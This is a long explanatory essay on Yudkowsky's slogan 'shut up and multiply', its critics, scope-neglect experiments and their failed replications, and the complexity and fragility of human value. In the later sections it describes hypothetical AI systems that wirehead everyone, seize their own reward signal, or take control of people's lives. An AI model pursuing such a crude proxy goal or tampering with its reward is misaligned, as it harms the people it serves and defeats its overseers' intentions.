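# Crude measures of value, AI goals and the dispute over moral calculation

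## What "shut up and multiply" means and what its critics object to

"Shut up and multiply" is a slogan for making moral decisions by giving every possible outcome a numerical value, multiplying each value by the outcome's probability, adding up the products and acting on the total, even when the answer feels wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, introduced it in January 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. It later became common on the forum LessWrong and among effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to decide where money and effort do the most good. The wording echoes "shut up and calculate", the physicist David Mermin's phrase for using the equations of quantum mechanics without asking what they mean, and some of Yudkowsky's critics apply Mermin's phrase to him.

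Some critics deny that harms to different people add up. Others accept the arithmetic but object to what gets counted. They argue that the number is a crude measure of what people care about, and that a powerful AI system built to raise it would do terrible things.

### The choice between 400 and 500 lives

The slogan comes from Yudkowsky's post "Circular Altruism", which he later revised for a book. The revised text is online as Read the Sequences' *Feeling Moral*. Yudkowsky begins it by supposing that a disease or a war is killing people and that there are only enough resources for one of two plans. The first plan saves 400 lives for certain. The second has a 90% chance of saving 500 lives and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Yudkowsky writes that most people choose the first plan, and he thinks they are foolish to do so because the second saves 450 lives on average (500 multiplied by 0.9).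 He assumes in passing that saving a life is worth the same no matter how many others are saved.

He then describes the same plans by how many people would die. If 500 people are in danger, 100 of them die for certain under the safe plan. Under the gamble, there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that all 500 do. He reports that a majority prefers the gamble when the plans are described this way, though the average number of deaths is still 100 under the safe plan and 50 under the gamble.

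The two wordings give readers different starting points. Someone who reads about lives saved starts by assuming that everyone will die, so saving 400 people is a sure gain, which people dislike risking. When the same outcome is described as 100 deaths, readers start with everyone alive and will gamble to avoid a sure loss. Psychologists call such reversals framing effects. Yudkowsky cites no experiment for his figures, and the two versions match only if the first also concerns exactly 500 people, which it doesn't state. If it does, anyone who goes by the feeling will choose a different plan depending on the wording. Yudkowsky argues that a human life is worth far more than the decider's comfort or discomfort with a plan, so one should "just shut up and multiply".

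The post went up on 22 January 2008, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Circular Altruism*, a later thread where LessWrong readers discussed it again. Its title refers to a demand for consistency. If one policy is better than a second, the second better than a third, and so on, the first must be better than the last. Yudkowsky also considers ordinary decisions, comparing a $700,000 fundraiser for one bone marrow transplant with spending the same money on mosquito nets, which would prevent about 200 children from dying of malaria, at $3,500 a child.

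### The procedure as one formula

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome one number, higher for better. The rule may be as simple as counting survivors, or so complicated that nobody could write it down. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Expected Utility Maximization*, in the online textbook utilitarianism.net, compares two charities. One would certainly save a single patient. The other would give 1,000 people a drug that has a 1% chance of working for all of them and otherwise works for none. The second charity saves ten lives in expectation and the first saves one, although the second has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

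Aggregation means combining benefits and harms to different people into one total. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Utilitarianism is a kind of consequentialism that says the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. A consequentialist may value things besides well-being, such as knowledge or equality, and may reject aggregation.

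The whole procedure fits on one line:

Choose the act *a* with the largest value of Σ P(outcome | *a*) × [v₁(outcome) + v₂(outcome) + … + vₙ(outcome)].

Here P(outcome | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if one does *a*, and v₁ to vₙ are its values for the *n* people it affects. The sign Σ means the sum over all the outcomes *a* might have. In the rescue case each person's value is 1 for living and 0 for dying, so the bracket is the number of survivors. The safe plan scores 1 × 400 = 400, and the gamble scores 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 0 = 450.

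Somebody who follows the slogan takes five steps:

1. Choose a quantity, which settles what the v's measure.
2. Add across people, which produces the bracket.
3. Weight by probability, which turns the brackets into an expected value.
4. Take the maximum, however unusual the winning act may be.
5. Obey the result, even against a strong feeling that it is wrong.

A person can accept some of these steps and reject others. In another essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky defends the fourth step with the case of a philanthropist who can spend $10 million on a cure for a rare disease that afflicts a hundred people or, with the same chance of success, on a cure for one that kills 10% of 100,000 people. Saving the hundred would be a splendid deed, but it would leave 10,000 to die, and Yudkowsky holds that the duty to save the larger number is as strong as the duty to save anyone at all.

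The fifth step is not part of the formula. In one of his anecdotes, a government agency received a report recommending a project as a cost-effective way to save lives. The agency rejected the report, saying that nobody can put a dollar value on human life, and then decided against the project. Its officials refused the calculation out of respect for life, and by the report's figures, people died as a result.

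Most of the dispute concerns the first step. The number of survivors is a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of what they care about. The true value it stands for includes how long and how well the survivors live, and what they mean to other people. Often the proxy is good enough. Several readers of "Circular Altruism" noticed that it fails if the 500 are the last people on Earth, because the gamble then carries a 10% risk of extinction. If the end of humanity is as bad as the loss of *E* further lives, the gamble scores 450 − 0.1*E*, which is below the safe plan's 400 when *E* exceeds 500. These readers used the same formula as Yudkowsky but got the opposite answer because they counted the harm of extinction, which he had left out.

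Another reader made the point with water. Taking a millilitre a day from each of 100,000 people removes 100 litres, while taking ten litres a day from one person removes only ten. Judged by the total amount of water removed, the second plan is better, even though it kills somebody. The total is easy to calculate, but harm does not increase in proportion to it.

### What Yudkowsky defends

Paul Gowder, a legal and political theorist, objected that both the slogan and the "utilitarianism" behind it rest on intuitions, moral judgements that seem right without being derived from others, and that Yudkowsky had not argued for the ones he used. Yudkowsky replied within days in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*. He agrees that moral arguments can only start from intuitions, and says a mind without any would be a rock. In his view, morality involves putting intuitions in order, using general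 principles to correct judgements about cases. Because "utilitarianism" can mean many things, he lists seven meanings and responds to each separately.

| Proposition | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Good consequences strictly determine which actions are right | Unsure about the phrasing |
| 2. Whether an action deserves praise depends on what consequences one could justifiably expect | True, he supposes, but people should not worry about earning praise |
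| 3. A 50% chance of something bad should weigh exactly half as much as the thing itself | Accepts |
| 4. Virtuous action always maximises expected utility under some utility function | Rejects |
| 5. Two harmful events are worse than one | Accepts |
| 6. The same harm to two separate people is exactly twice as bad as to one | Accepts |
| 7. However much worse harm A is than harm B, some tiny chance of A is better than B for certain | Accepts |

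He accepts propositions 3 and 6, the third and second steps of the procedure, without reservation. He argues that the worth of saving one life cannot depend on how many people are alive elsewhere, so saving three lives is worth three times as much as saving one. He also appeals to repeated choice. Someone who puts $20 into each of five projects that save 5,000 lives apiece saves 25,000 lives, when the same $100 could have gone to a single project that saves 50,000. Anyone who prefers saving 50,000 lives to saving 25,000 has a reason to add up the results of separate decisions.

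His refusal of proposition 4 is harder to interpret because he gives no reason for it. A reader commenting on *The Intuitions Behind Utilitarianism* on LessWrong asked what he multiplies if not some function of the consequences, and argued that if he does multiply such a function, he at least acts as though he believed proposition 4. The question is fair, but his position can be read as consistent. The propositions he accepts concern how bad outcomes and risks are, while proposition 4 concerns every virtuous action. A person could add up harms strictly without thinking that all virtue consists in maximising. This is a reconstruction, however, and it leaves open which decisions he would exempt from the arithmetic.

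The essay's one example is music, whose value Yudkowsky says is more than a pleasure centre lighting up. He would rather have people compose it than machine-learning algorithms that feel nothing, so that someone has the joy of composing, and he accepts that its value may be more complicated still. These complications all concern the value of a single event. Once that value is settled, he does not want quantities and probabilities to complicate it further. He writes that he cares about the journey when it comes to music, but multiplies when lives are at stake.

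The slogan's sympathisers did not ask people to follow it in every decision. Brian Tomasik (2009), in *Yudkowsky on "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"*, told a utilitarian discussion forum that people have tribal motives and limited empathy, and that it may be too much to demand that they shut up and multiply over every cent. The Yudkowsky piece he was discussing advises treating the warm feeling of giving and the good that a gift does as two separate purchases.

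### The charge that the number is too simple

Readers began objecting under the original post. One accepted multiplying probability by utility but complained that Yudkowsky was not following his own advice, because his utility function was too simple. This is the earliest short statement of the charge. A reader of the follow-up essay developed it, arguing that adding up every moment of pleasure and pain in a life would come nowhere near the value of that life, just as a song is worth more than the sum of its notes. This second reader called Yudkowsky's basic argument valid and important, but objected to its inputs.

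Another reader was certain that a 99% chance of saving 1,000 people beats saving one person for sure, but uncertain whether saving one for sure is morally equal to saving two on the toss of a coin. This reader argued that models should fit the facts, whereas this one didn't fit people's moral judgements and people were being urged to live up to it. Someone replied that Yudkowsky was proposing how people should judge and had never claimed to describe how they do. That is correct, but he still needs to give a reason to prefer the model where it conflicts with people's judgements.

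In the comments on the follow-up essay, another reader suggested that the slogan only expresses a taste for mathematical proportion, which Yudkowsky feels more strongly than his taste for good feelings. Yudkowsky denied this, replying that he wants to save as many lives as possible and that, with limited resources, any method that does not add up lives will save fewer. His reply is strong if the aim is to maximize the number of lives saved, but it is no answer to someone who doubts that this is the whole aim.

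A participant in the later LessWrong reading of "Circular Altruism" rejected the framework altogether, arguing that morality is fundamentally about things one does not do to other people, not about ranking states of the world. On this view, a poisoner causes a death, but a passer-by who fails to throw a drowning swimmer a lifebelt does not, since the swimmer would have drowned anyway. The critic objects to consequentialism itself, so assigning better values to outcomes would not answer the objection.

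The best-known form of the charge, which involves an AI, appeared in a LessWrong post called *Complexity of value has implications for Torture vs Specks*. "Torture vs Specks" is Yudkowsky's thought experiment about whether fifty years of torture for one person is worse than a speck of dust in the eye for each of an unimaginably large number of people. The post's author objects to measuring both on a single scale from pain to pleasure, because human value has more dimensions than that, and losing even one of them could make the future worthless. The author predicts that an AI using such a scale "would probably just wirehead everyone", which means stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains directly and for ever.

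This prediction follows if the score contains only pleasure, because friendship, knowledge and freedom then count merely as ways of producing it. Direct stimulation produces more pleasure with less effort, so a system that maximizes the score will replace them all with stimulation. The error enters at the first step of the procedure, and carrying out the later steps correctly does not remove it.

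Replies to the post were mostly hostile, but they correctly identified one mistake. The author had inferred from the complexity of value that utility cannot be a single number, and had even suggested that the calculation needs exotic many-dimensional numbers. Commenters explained that a list such as freedom, happiness, love, beauty and fun is not yet a utility function, since it cannot rank two outcomes when each is better in some respect. Scoring each of the five goods and adding the scores gives a utility function, and so does taking the lowest score. A world that scores 9, 9, 9, 9 and 0 beats a world that scores 5 on every good by 36 to 25 under the first rule, but loses by 0 to 5 under the second. The second rule treats the loss of one good as the loss of everything, which is what the author feared, and it still returns a single number.

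Another commenter offered the author a better argument: the people with dust in their eyes presumably have views about the dilemma too, and most of them are not utilitarians. Someone who decides by calculation and claims to serve people's preferences, but ignores their preferences about how to decide, must be confident of understanding morality better than those people do.

The author first conceded some ground in an added note that distinguishes easy comparisons from hard ones. Comparing five years of torture with fifty is easy because both are amounts of the same thing, but comparing torture with dust specks requires understanding how unlike things compare. The author then admitted having gone "off the rails" and replaced the original claim with a weaker one: there is a correct way to reason about human values, but nobody yet knows what it is, and this ignorance should make people less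 confident in consequentialist reasoning, which might rest on fundamentally wrong assumptions.

A commenter asked what makes anyone sure that a single correct way exists. The rest of the claim is easy to accept but settles much less than the first version did. Doubt about the measure lowers confidence in the total without showing which option is better, and it applies equally to the opposing intuition. The doubt matters less in the choice between 400 and 500 lives, because both plans deliver the same kind of good and most plausible measures will agree on which is better unless something like extinction is at stake. When the options deliver different kinds of good, the ranking may depend entirely on a rule for combining those goods that nobody has justified.

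### One author on both sides

The critics took their premise from Yudkowsky. On 6 December 2007, less than seven weeks before the slogan appeared, he published *Fake Utility Functions*, a post against trying to reduce morality to one principle (date from *[SEQ RERUN] Fake Utility Functions*). He argued that people who claim to follow a single principle use their other values to choose which acts to justify by it, and that they would justify different acts if they followed only the principle. He compared squeezing human morality into a simple utility function to compressing a large computer file down to 10 bits. His introduction to *Complexity of value*, last edited in 2016, applies the point to machines, saying that an AI that directly wants simple things will not do acceptably right things. His related thesis, the fragility of value, is that leaving one component out of a goal can remove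 nearly all the worth of the outcome.

The same writer tells people to multiply and warns that a powerful system pursuing a simple goal would be disastrous. His way of reconciling them is to distinguish where to go from how to get there. The v's in the formula determine where to go and may be as complex as human beings are, while the sums and probabilities used to get there are simple "because they are math". On paper the two positions are consistent, since a short formula can contain an enormously long function.

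Nobody has the long function, so a person who multiplies today uses a count of lives or some other proxy. That is the kind of simple quantity that Yudkowsky says no AI should have as its goal. If he is right both that people should multiply and that no AI should have such a goal, there must be some reason why a count of lives is safe for a person choosing between two rescue plans but dangerous as the goal of a machine that can search through every possible plan.

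## Experiments showing that moral feeling ignores quantity

A count of lives is a crude proxy, but a person who refuses to count has to rely on feeling. Yudkowsky's case for multiplying depends partly on evidence of scope neglect, which is psychologists' term for concern that barely rises with the number of lives or things at stake. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* he concludes that the brain cannot multiply by eight. The experiments behind that remark vary widely in quality, and recent large replications have failed to reproduce the best-known kind of result, in which one named child attracts more money than a group.

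### What people would pay to save birds

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon expected the authorities to demand compensation for the harm to nature, including the loss felt by people who would never visit the coast. Economists estimate such losses by contingent valuation, which surveys people on what they would pay for something they cannot buy in a market. Exxon hired a group at the Research Triangle Institute, a nonprofit in North Carolina, to find out whether the method works.

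In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues surveyed 1,205 adults at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta about migratory waterfowl. Respondents read that birds were dying after landing in ponds of waste oil, and that wire nets over the ponds would prevent this. The survey then asked for the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, for the nets. One group read that the nets would save about 2,000 birds a year, a second group 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group. The averages implied a price of four cents per bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third.

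Some features of the survey make this result weaker evidence than it seems. Each questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million birds on the migration route, which was "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent", so anyone who looked at the percentages saw a very small loss in all three cases. The researchers set aside 350 of the 1,205 answers, mostly because they were not numbers or came from people protesting against the question. The remaining answers varied so widely that the small rise for 200,000 birds would have been statistically significant only if the samples had been at least twice as large.

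Household budgets also make it unreasonable to expect offers to rise in strict proportion to the number of birds. A family that would pay $80 a year for 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 for 200,000, and few families could afford that. Limited income explains why the third group did not offer a hundred times as much as the first, but not why the typical person in each group offered the same $25.

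The team's second experiment, with 1,607 people, has attracted far less attention. Some respondents valued a programme that dealt only with small oil spills, and others valued one that included the same measures and also dealt with large spills. People did not offer more for the larger programme, and when they named their own figure, the average was higher for the smaller one. The form of the question affected the answers more than the size of the programme did. Of the people asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34% agreed, but only 3% of those who chose their own figure offered that much.

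Desvousges and colleagues concluded that such surveys were not reliable enough to decide what a polluter should pay, a result that favored Exxon, which funded the work. In the 2010 edition, Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, wrote that the company had not influenced the choice or conduct of the studies, and William Desvousges recalled that he had expected the bird survey to pass the test easily. The work is worth considering despite its funding, but it tested a survey method and offers only indirect evidence about how much people care.

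Yudkowsky gives the wrong location for another environmental survey when he writes that people will pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. In an earlier essay, "Scope Insensitivity" (2007), he correctly places the survey in four western American states and credits the figure to the economists Daniel McFadden and Gregory Leonard. Ontario seems to come from another result in that essay, Daniel Kahneman's finding about what Toronto residents would pay to clean up polluted lakes. McFadden was also on Exxon's team of economists, so two of the results that writers cite most often for scope neglect are connected to the same lawsuit.

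### Whether the surveys measured value at all

The bird study changed how economists design surveys. In 1993 an expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recommended that any survey of this kind pass a scope test, in which separate groups of respondents must give higher values when the survey describes greater harm. In a 2010 foreword to the work by Desvousges and colleagues, Boyle points out that this is a harder test than shoppers ever face. A shopper can compare the small and large packets side by side, but each person at the mall saw only one number of birds.

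Economists have since moved towards choice experiments, which show each respondent several levels of protection at different prices. Boyle cites one comparison in which this format produced more sensitivity to scope than a conventional survey on the same subject. He adds that it may also exaggerate what people would pay, and that it is still hard to establish whether survey values respond to scope. The improved surveys do show that people can take quantity into account, at least when the survey shows them the quantities.

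Kahneman and Jack Knetsch offered a different explanation in 1992. They argued that people who answer such surveys are buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of having contributed to a worthy cause. Saving birds is the same cause whether the number is 2,000 or 200,000, so people pay about the same for the satisfaction. Other economists attacked the questionnaires behind this claim. But if it is right, the $25 is the price of a feeling, and it does not show that respondents consider 200,000 birds no more valuable than 2,000. This explanation fits Yudkowsky's advice to buy good feelings and good results separately.

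### The same lives in a larger camp

People are not used to pricing birds and wilderness, so a better test of the slogan uses human lives and leaves money out. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) reports three such studies with American students. The studies drew on a pattern that nineteenth-century psychologists found in the senses. People easily notice an extra candle in a dark room, for example, but not in a bright one. The usual formula is ψ = *k*φ^β, in which φ is the physical size of a stimulus, ψ is how large it feels, *k* is a constant and β is an exponent, typically below 1. Earlier research on death tolls in wars had found a β of 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths feels only about twice as large.

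In the first study, 54 students rated government programmes in pairs. Two of the programmes would each provide clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme with a plan for roads or a plan for jobs, never with the other water programme, and they favoured it more when it served the small camp. When asked directly afterwards, 44% said it was better to save lives in the small camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the large one.

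The second study asked 162 students about sending a plane whose equipment could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated the plane's benefit on a scale from 0 to 8, giving it an average of 6.46 for a small camp and 4.54 for a large one. They were willing to send it to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large camps 59%. The researchers had first removed the 17% of participants who wrongly thought that the plane would save more people in a small camp.

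Such a preference could be sensible, since a small supply of water might cause a riot in a huge camp, and refugees there might catch the disease again. Few students in the first study mentioned either danger. The second study offers better evidence that these dangers don't explain the preference. Both would be worst in a large camp with hardly any other aid, but the students rated the plane lower for large camps by just as much when those camps already had nearly all the water they needed.

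In the third study, 165 students imagined running a medical foundation and stated the minimum number of lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. Almost two thirds raised the number when the disease killed more people. In that group, the median requirement was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% set the same requirement for every disease, and their median was 100 lives.

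The same students then ranked three treatments whose results appeared together. One would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, another 15,000 of 160,000, and the last 20,000 of 290,000. This time most ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only 16% by the proportion. A change of wording had a similar effect in the research on wars. When people read about deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose from 0.32 to 0.99, which means their responses were almost exactly proportional to the number of deaths.

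These results support the slogan better than the bird survey does. The students were judging identical benefits, their budgets played no part, and many dropped the preference once they could compare the options, so it looks like a mistake by their own standards. However, the samples were small and consisted of students, and 44% of the first group defended the small camp even when asked about it openly.

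Researchers disagree about the cause. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, attributes the pattern to diminishing sensitivity and calls it a "profound incoherence": people vigorously protect a single life in danger, but that life loses its value to them when many others are also in danger. An article from the British Academy proposes that people judge a death toll by comparing it with the tolls they usually hear about. Most deadly events kill few people, so a rise from five deaths to fifty moves a toll past many remembered events, while adding 45 deaths to a toll of 100,000 moves it past almost none. If so, people in countries used to disasters should react differently from people elsewhere. On either account, the feeling depends on something other than how much good a rescue would do.

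### One sick child and eight

In the studies so far, concern levels off as numbers rise. Some researchers claim that it can fall, a pattern that *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* separates from mere flattening. Yudkowsky calls one such result the worst case of scope neglect he has heard of. It comes from Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, who told 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem about a new drug that would cure either one sick child or eight. The cost was 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in both cases, so a gift towards the group's treatment would do eight times as much good. The students also received differing amounts of personal detail. Their average offers, in shekels, were:

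| Details given | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.17 | 44.11 |
| Age | 26.45 | 46.97 |
| Age and name | 73.19 | 44.74 |
| Age, name and photograph | 83.90 | 43.48 |

Yudkowsky quotes the psychologist Paul Slovic's summary that individual children received far more than the whole group. That is true of the bottom row. When no details were given, one child and eight children received almost the same sum, which is ordinary scope neglect. When only age was given, the group received more, but the difference may be due to chance, because each cell had about 30 students and their answers varied widely.

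Kogut and Ritov repeated the comparison with 112 students and again found that a photograph and a name raised offers for one child but not for eight. Students who read about a single identified child also reported more distress, and those who felt more distress offered more. In a last experiment, 78 students could give real money, including the ten shekels they had earned for taking part. They gave an average of 6.37 shekels to a single identified child and 3.22 to the identified group.

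In a companion paper, *The singularity effect of identified victims* (2005), Kogut and Ritov found that the preference reverses when people have to choose between giving to the child and giving to the group. Culture may also matter. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, report that people from collectivist backgrounds, which emphasise interdependence, were more likely to give similar amounts to one child and to eight, which is still far from giving in proportion to the number of children.

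### The replications

The identified-victim effect is the tendency to give more to a known individual than to unknown or statistical victims. Recent evidence for it is weak. In 2024 a research team reported a close replication of Kogut and Ritov's second experiment with 2,003 Americans recruited online. An identified child attracted no larger contributions than an unidentified one. The interaction between identification and group size explained about 6% of the variation in the original experiment and essentially none in the replication.

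The other study that advocates of calculation often cite is *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). In its field experiments, an appeal with a photograph of Rokia, a poor girl in Mali, raised more money than an appeal that gave the number of people in need. When the researchers taught some donors about this discrepancy, those donors gave less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones, so total giving fell. "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness", the researchers said, according to *The Psychologist*.

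If that finding held, it would be awkward for anyone who promotes the slogan, because telling people to think about numbers would make them less generous and no wiser. The finding also depends on a difference existing in the first place. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an online atlas of replications, lists only one, published by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and classes it as a failure. On a 0-to-1 scale of explained variation, they found an effect of .000, with a confidence interval that reached only .003, compared with .062 for the original Kogut and Ritov interaction.

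Identifying a victim may still increase donations in some settings, despite two failed replications with American participants. Kogut and Ritov suspected that the effect was confined to victims from the donor's own group, and their original participants were Israeli students who read about Israeli children. Still, a sample of 2,003 is much stronger evidence than one of 112, so the identified-victim effect is not an established fact about how people give.

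The failures do less to weaken the evidence for scope neglect itself, because a finding that a named child receives no more than an unnamed one does not show whether eight children receive more than one. Yudkowsky's claim that the brain cannot multiply by eight depends only on the flat pattern in the top row of the table, which also appears in the refugee studies, where no names or photographs were used. There is now little evidence for his more striking claim, that people will pay more to help one child than to help eight.

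### What counting gains and how it goes wrong

Scope neglect matters most when good causes differ widely in how much good they do. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in "The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health" (2013) that they differ enormously. He used estimates from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a 2006 reference work that compared health programmes by the years of healthy life they save. Among 108 programmes, $1,000 bought from 0.02 to 300 such years, with a median of 5. The best programme was 15,000 times as effective as the worst and 60 times as effective as the median.

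If the figures are right, giving $1,000 to the median programme instead of the best one provides 295 fewer years of healthy life. The donor would not feel the difference, because both programmes help sick people and both gifts feel generous. This is the practical case for calculating, and it holds whether or not photographs affect donors. It requires only that people's concern varies much less between programmes than the good those programmes do.

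In 2011 the American charity evaluator GiveWell examined the same reference work's estimate that treating children for intestinal worms cost $3.41 for each year of healthy life. GiveWell obtained the underlying spreadsheet, found five errors in it and calculated a corrected cost of $326.43, which is 96 times as high. $1,000 would buy about 293 years of healthy life at the published cost, near the top of Ord's range, but only about three at the corrected cost, which is below his median.

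An error of that size can cancel most of the benefit of counting. If the best of Ord's programmes were also a hundred times worse than its published figure, it would still be 150 times as good as the worst, but no longer better than the median. The danger is greatest at the top of a list, because an estimate that is too high by mistake is more likely to end up there (statisticians call this the optimiser's curse). Donors who followed the published deworming figure would have been multiplying correctly with a false number. However, GiveWell could find the mistake because somebody had written the calculation down, and nobody can check a feeling that one cause is more deserving than another in the same way.

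### From feeling to value

Yudkowsky argues that a flat response to numbers cannot reflect a moral truth. He asks why, if other children's good fortune made one child's matter less, helping a single child would still be worthwhile in a world that already contains billions of children. The refugee studies give him some support, because many people abandon the flat response when they see the options together. People also dispute whether explaining the origin of an intuition is enough to discredit it.

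Most people, however, switch to the judgement that saving more lives is better, which is weaker than the judgement that saving twice as many is twice as good. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues assume the stronger claim, writing that they believe "a life is a life" in most circumstances and that saving 200 people is worth twice as much as saving 100. Their experiments measure how far people depart from that standard, not whether the standard is right. Someone who thought that each additional life saved adds value, but less than the one before, would also rank 20,000 lives above 10,000 and treat the two refugee camps alike.

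Yudkowsky's choice between saving 400 people for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500 illustrates the difference. Suppose the value of saving *n* lives were *n* to the power 0.32, the curve that researchers found for deaths in wars. The safe plan would then score about 6.8 and the gamble about 6.6, so a person who multiplied correctly would choose the safe plan. Yudkowsky's answer, the gamble, requires value to be proportional to the number of lives, or at least to rise more steeply than that curve. His argument that each life counts the same, however many others there are, is a moral one, and experiments showing that people's feelings do not keep pace with numbers cannot establish it.

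## Turning everything of value into one number

Counting survivors is enough to compare two rescue plans because both deliver the same good. But most decisions involve different kinds of goods. A health service has to weigh pain relief against extra years of life, and anyone who gives an AI a goal for the whole future has to account for everything that makes a future worth having. The first step of the procedure, choosing the quantity, requires a rule that turns all these goods into one number. Yudkowsky doesn't object to using one number, but he fears that people will leave something out of the rule and that a powerful machine following it would then produce a future worth almost nothing.

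### Futures with one thing missing

Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile by imagining a good future with one ingredient removed. In his example, a powerful system shares every human value except the dislike of monotony. It uses a small part of its resources to find the best experience a mind can have, and the rest to fill the universe with minds that have this experience over and over. He grants that the experience may be well worth having once. He writes in *In Praise of Boredom* that sympathy, boredom and consciousness would top his list of qualities where losing any one would mean losing most of the future's expected value.

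Once an agent has found the best way to get what it wants, it will go on seeking novelty only if novelty is part of its goal. Otherwise, more exploration is a waste by its own standard. Some readers argued that boredom would develop on its own, because an agent that keeps repeating one action is stuck, and any system that has to do science or build spaceships needs to explore. That is true only while the agent still has something to learn.

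His other example, in *Fake Utility Functions*, is a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) whose goals include everything people want for themselves except control over their own lives. He thinks the result could be worse than death, and points out that Jack Williamson had already described it in the story "With Folded Hands", where robots built to protect people forbid anything that might harm them.

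Both examples depend on Yudkowsky's claim that evolution left people with many separate desires, none of them derived from the others. A mother, for instance, does not love her daughter as a means to something else. Simple goals look adequate because the things people want usually go together. Giving people a little more freedom tends to make them happier, so a system with little power whose only goal was happiness might promote freedom. *Complexity of value* argues that a system with enough power would instead make a large number of brains and set them all to maximum happiness, because that would produce more happiness.

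The same page breaks the thesis into three propositions. The first is that value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. The second is that no clever principle compresses those facts into something short. The third is that value is fragile. If an exact description of a worthwhile life took 1,000 bytes of computer memory, a machine working from 950 of them might produce none of the value instead of 95% of it. The missing bytes might include the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the life.

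The argument for the second proposition rests partly on counting. There are far fewer short files than long ones, so hardly any 1,000-byte files can be compressed even to 990 bytes. The page puts the share at fewer than 1 in 1,024, and the true figure is nearer 1 in 10²⁴. But this argument treats human values like a file picked at random, and English prose and tables of planetary positions compress well because they are not random. The failure of past attempts, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure, is better evidence, though only for people who already agree that Bentham failed.

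The thesis is also narrower than its slogan suggests, because it covers only goals that programmers write down in advance, without letting the machine learn from people. The page calls it impossible to write out a rule for recognising pictures of cats, and says that writing out a definition of worthwhile happiness would be at least as hard. That was fair for hand-written rules, but programs have since learned to recognise cats from examples. The page already addresses this reply, saying that examples may leave some distinctions open because no situation in the training data happened to depend on them.

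### Wireheading and the experience machine

Wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, takes its name from science fiction. The idea goes back to the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever repeatedly to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. Writers on AI also use the word for a machine that takes control of its own reward signal and neglects its task.

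*Complexity of value* describes an imaginary conversation in which a programmer asks an AI for worthwhile happiness. The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that all receive high rewards. After more explanation, it proposes a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, then a human in a holodeck, the simulated world of *Star Trek*. The programmer objects that friends ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. Each objection adds a requirement that the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

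The holodeck closely resembles a thought experiment that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Scientists offer to connect a person's brain to a machine that can provide any experience. Someone inside it would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought that people would refuse a lifetime of this because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have the experience of it. They also want contact with a reality that nobody designed for them.

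Wireheading and Nozick's experience machine count against different theories. Wireheading removes everything from a life except pleasure, so it is a problem for someone who thinks only pleasure matters, but not for someone who also values rich and varied experience. Nozick's machine provides all the rich and varied experience anyone could want. Someone who still refuses it must think that something matters besides how life feels from the inside, and no measure based on experience, however detailed, can include that.

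### The hedonist's answer

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. A hedonist can admit that most people recoil from the wire and the machine, and reply that the recoil is a mistake. Friendship and freedom nearly always bring pleasure, so people learn to want them, and they keep wanting them even when they imagine getting the pleasure another way. A miser similarly keeps wanting money after losing all interest in what it buys.

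People may also refuse the machine for reasons unconnected with reality, such as distrust of the equipment or attachment to the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the second explanation in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they had always lived in such a machine and to say whether they wanted to leave. Among those told nothing about their real lives, only about half chose to leave. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, nearly all of them should have left. But the result does not show that they cared only about pleasure, since staying also preserved the friends and projects they believed they had.

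Some hedonists openly accept the consequences. *Against Against Boredom* quotes one who looks forward to a time when technology can improve life no further and people could consider "editing boredom out of our lives". The post objects by sketching a theory in which a good agent tries to keep as many future states as possible within reach. A mind content with a single state would give up the others. That explains why deleting boredom seems wrong, but maximizing the number of reachable states is itself a very simple goal, so anyone who thinks that value is complex would find the theory awkward to rely on.

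Yudkowsky objects to people who claim to follow a single principle, and he offers a test of whether they mean it. They usually defend the principle by pointing to its pleasant side effects, for instance by saying that a machine devoted to complexity would encourage mothers to love their children. If they really valued only complexity, he argues, they would say that a mother's love is worth having only because it is complex, and that it would lose its worth if it became simpler. Many enthusiasts fail this test, but a consistent hedonist passes it by agreeing that a friendship that never brought anyone pleasure would be worthless.

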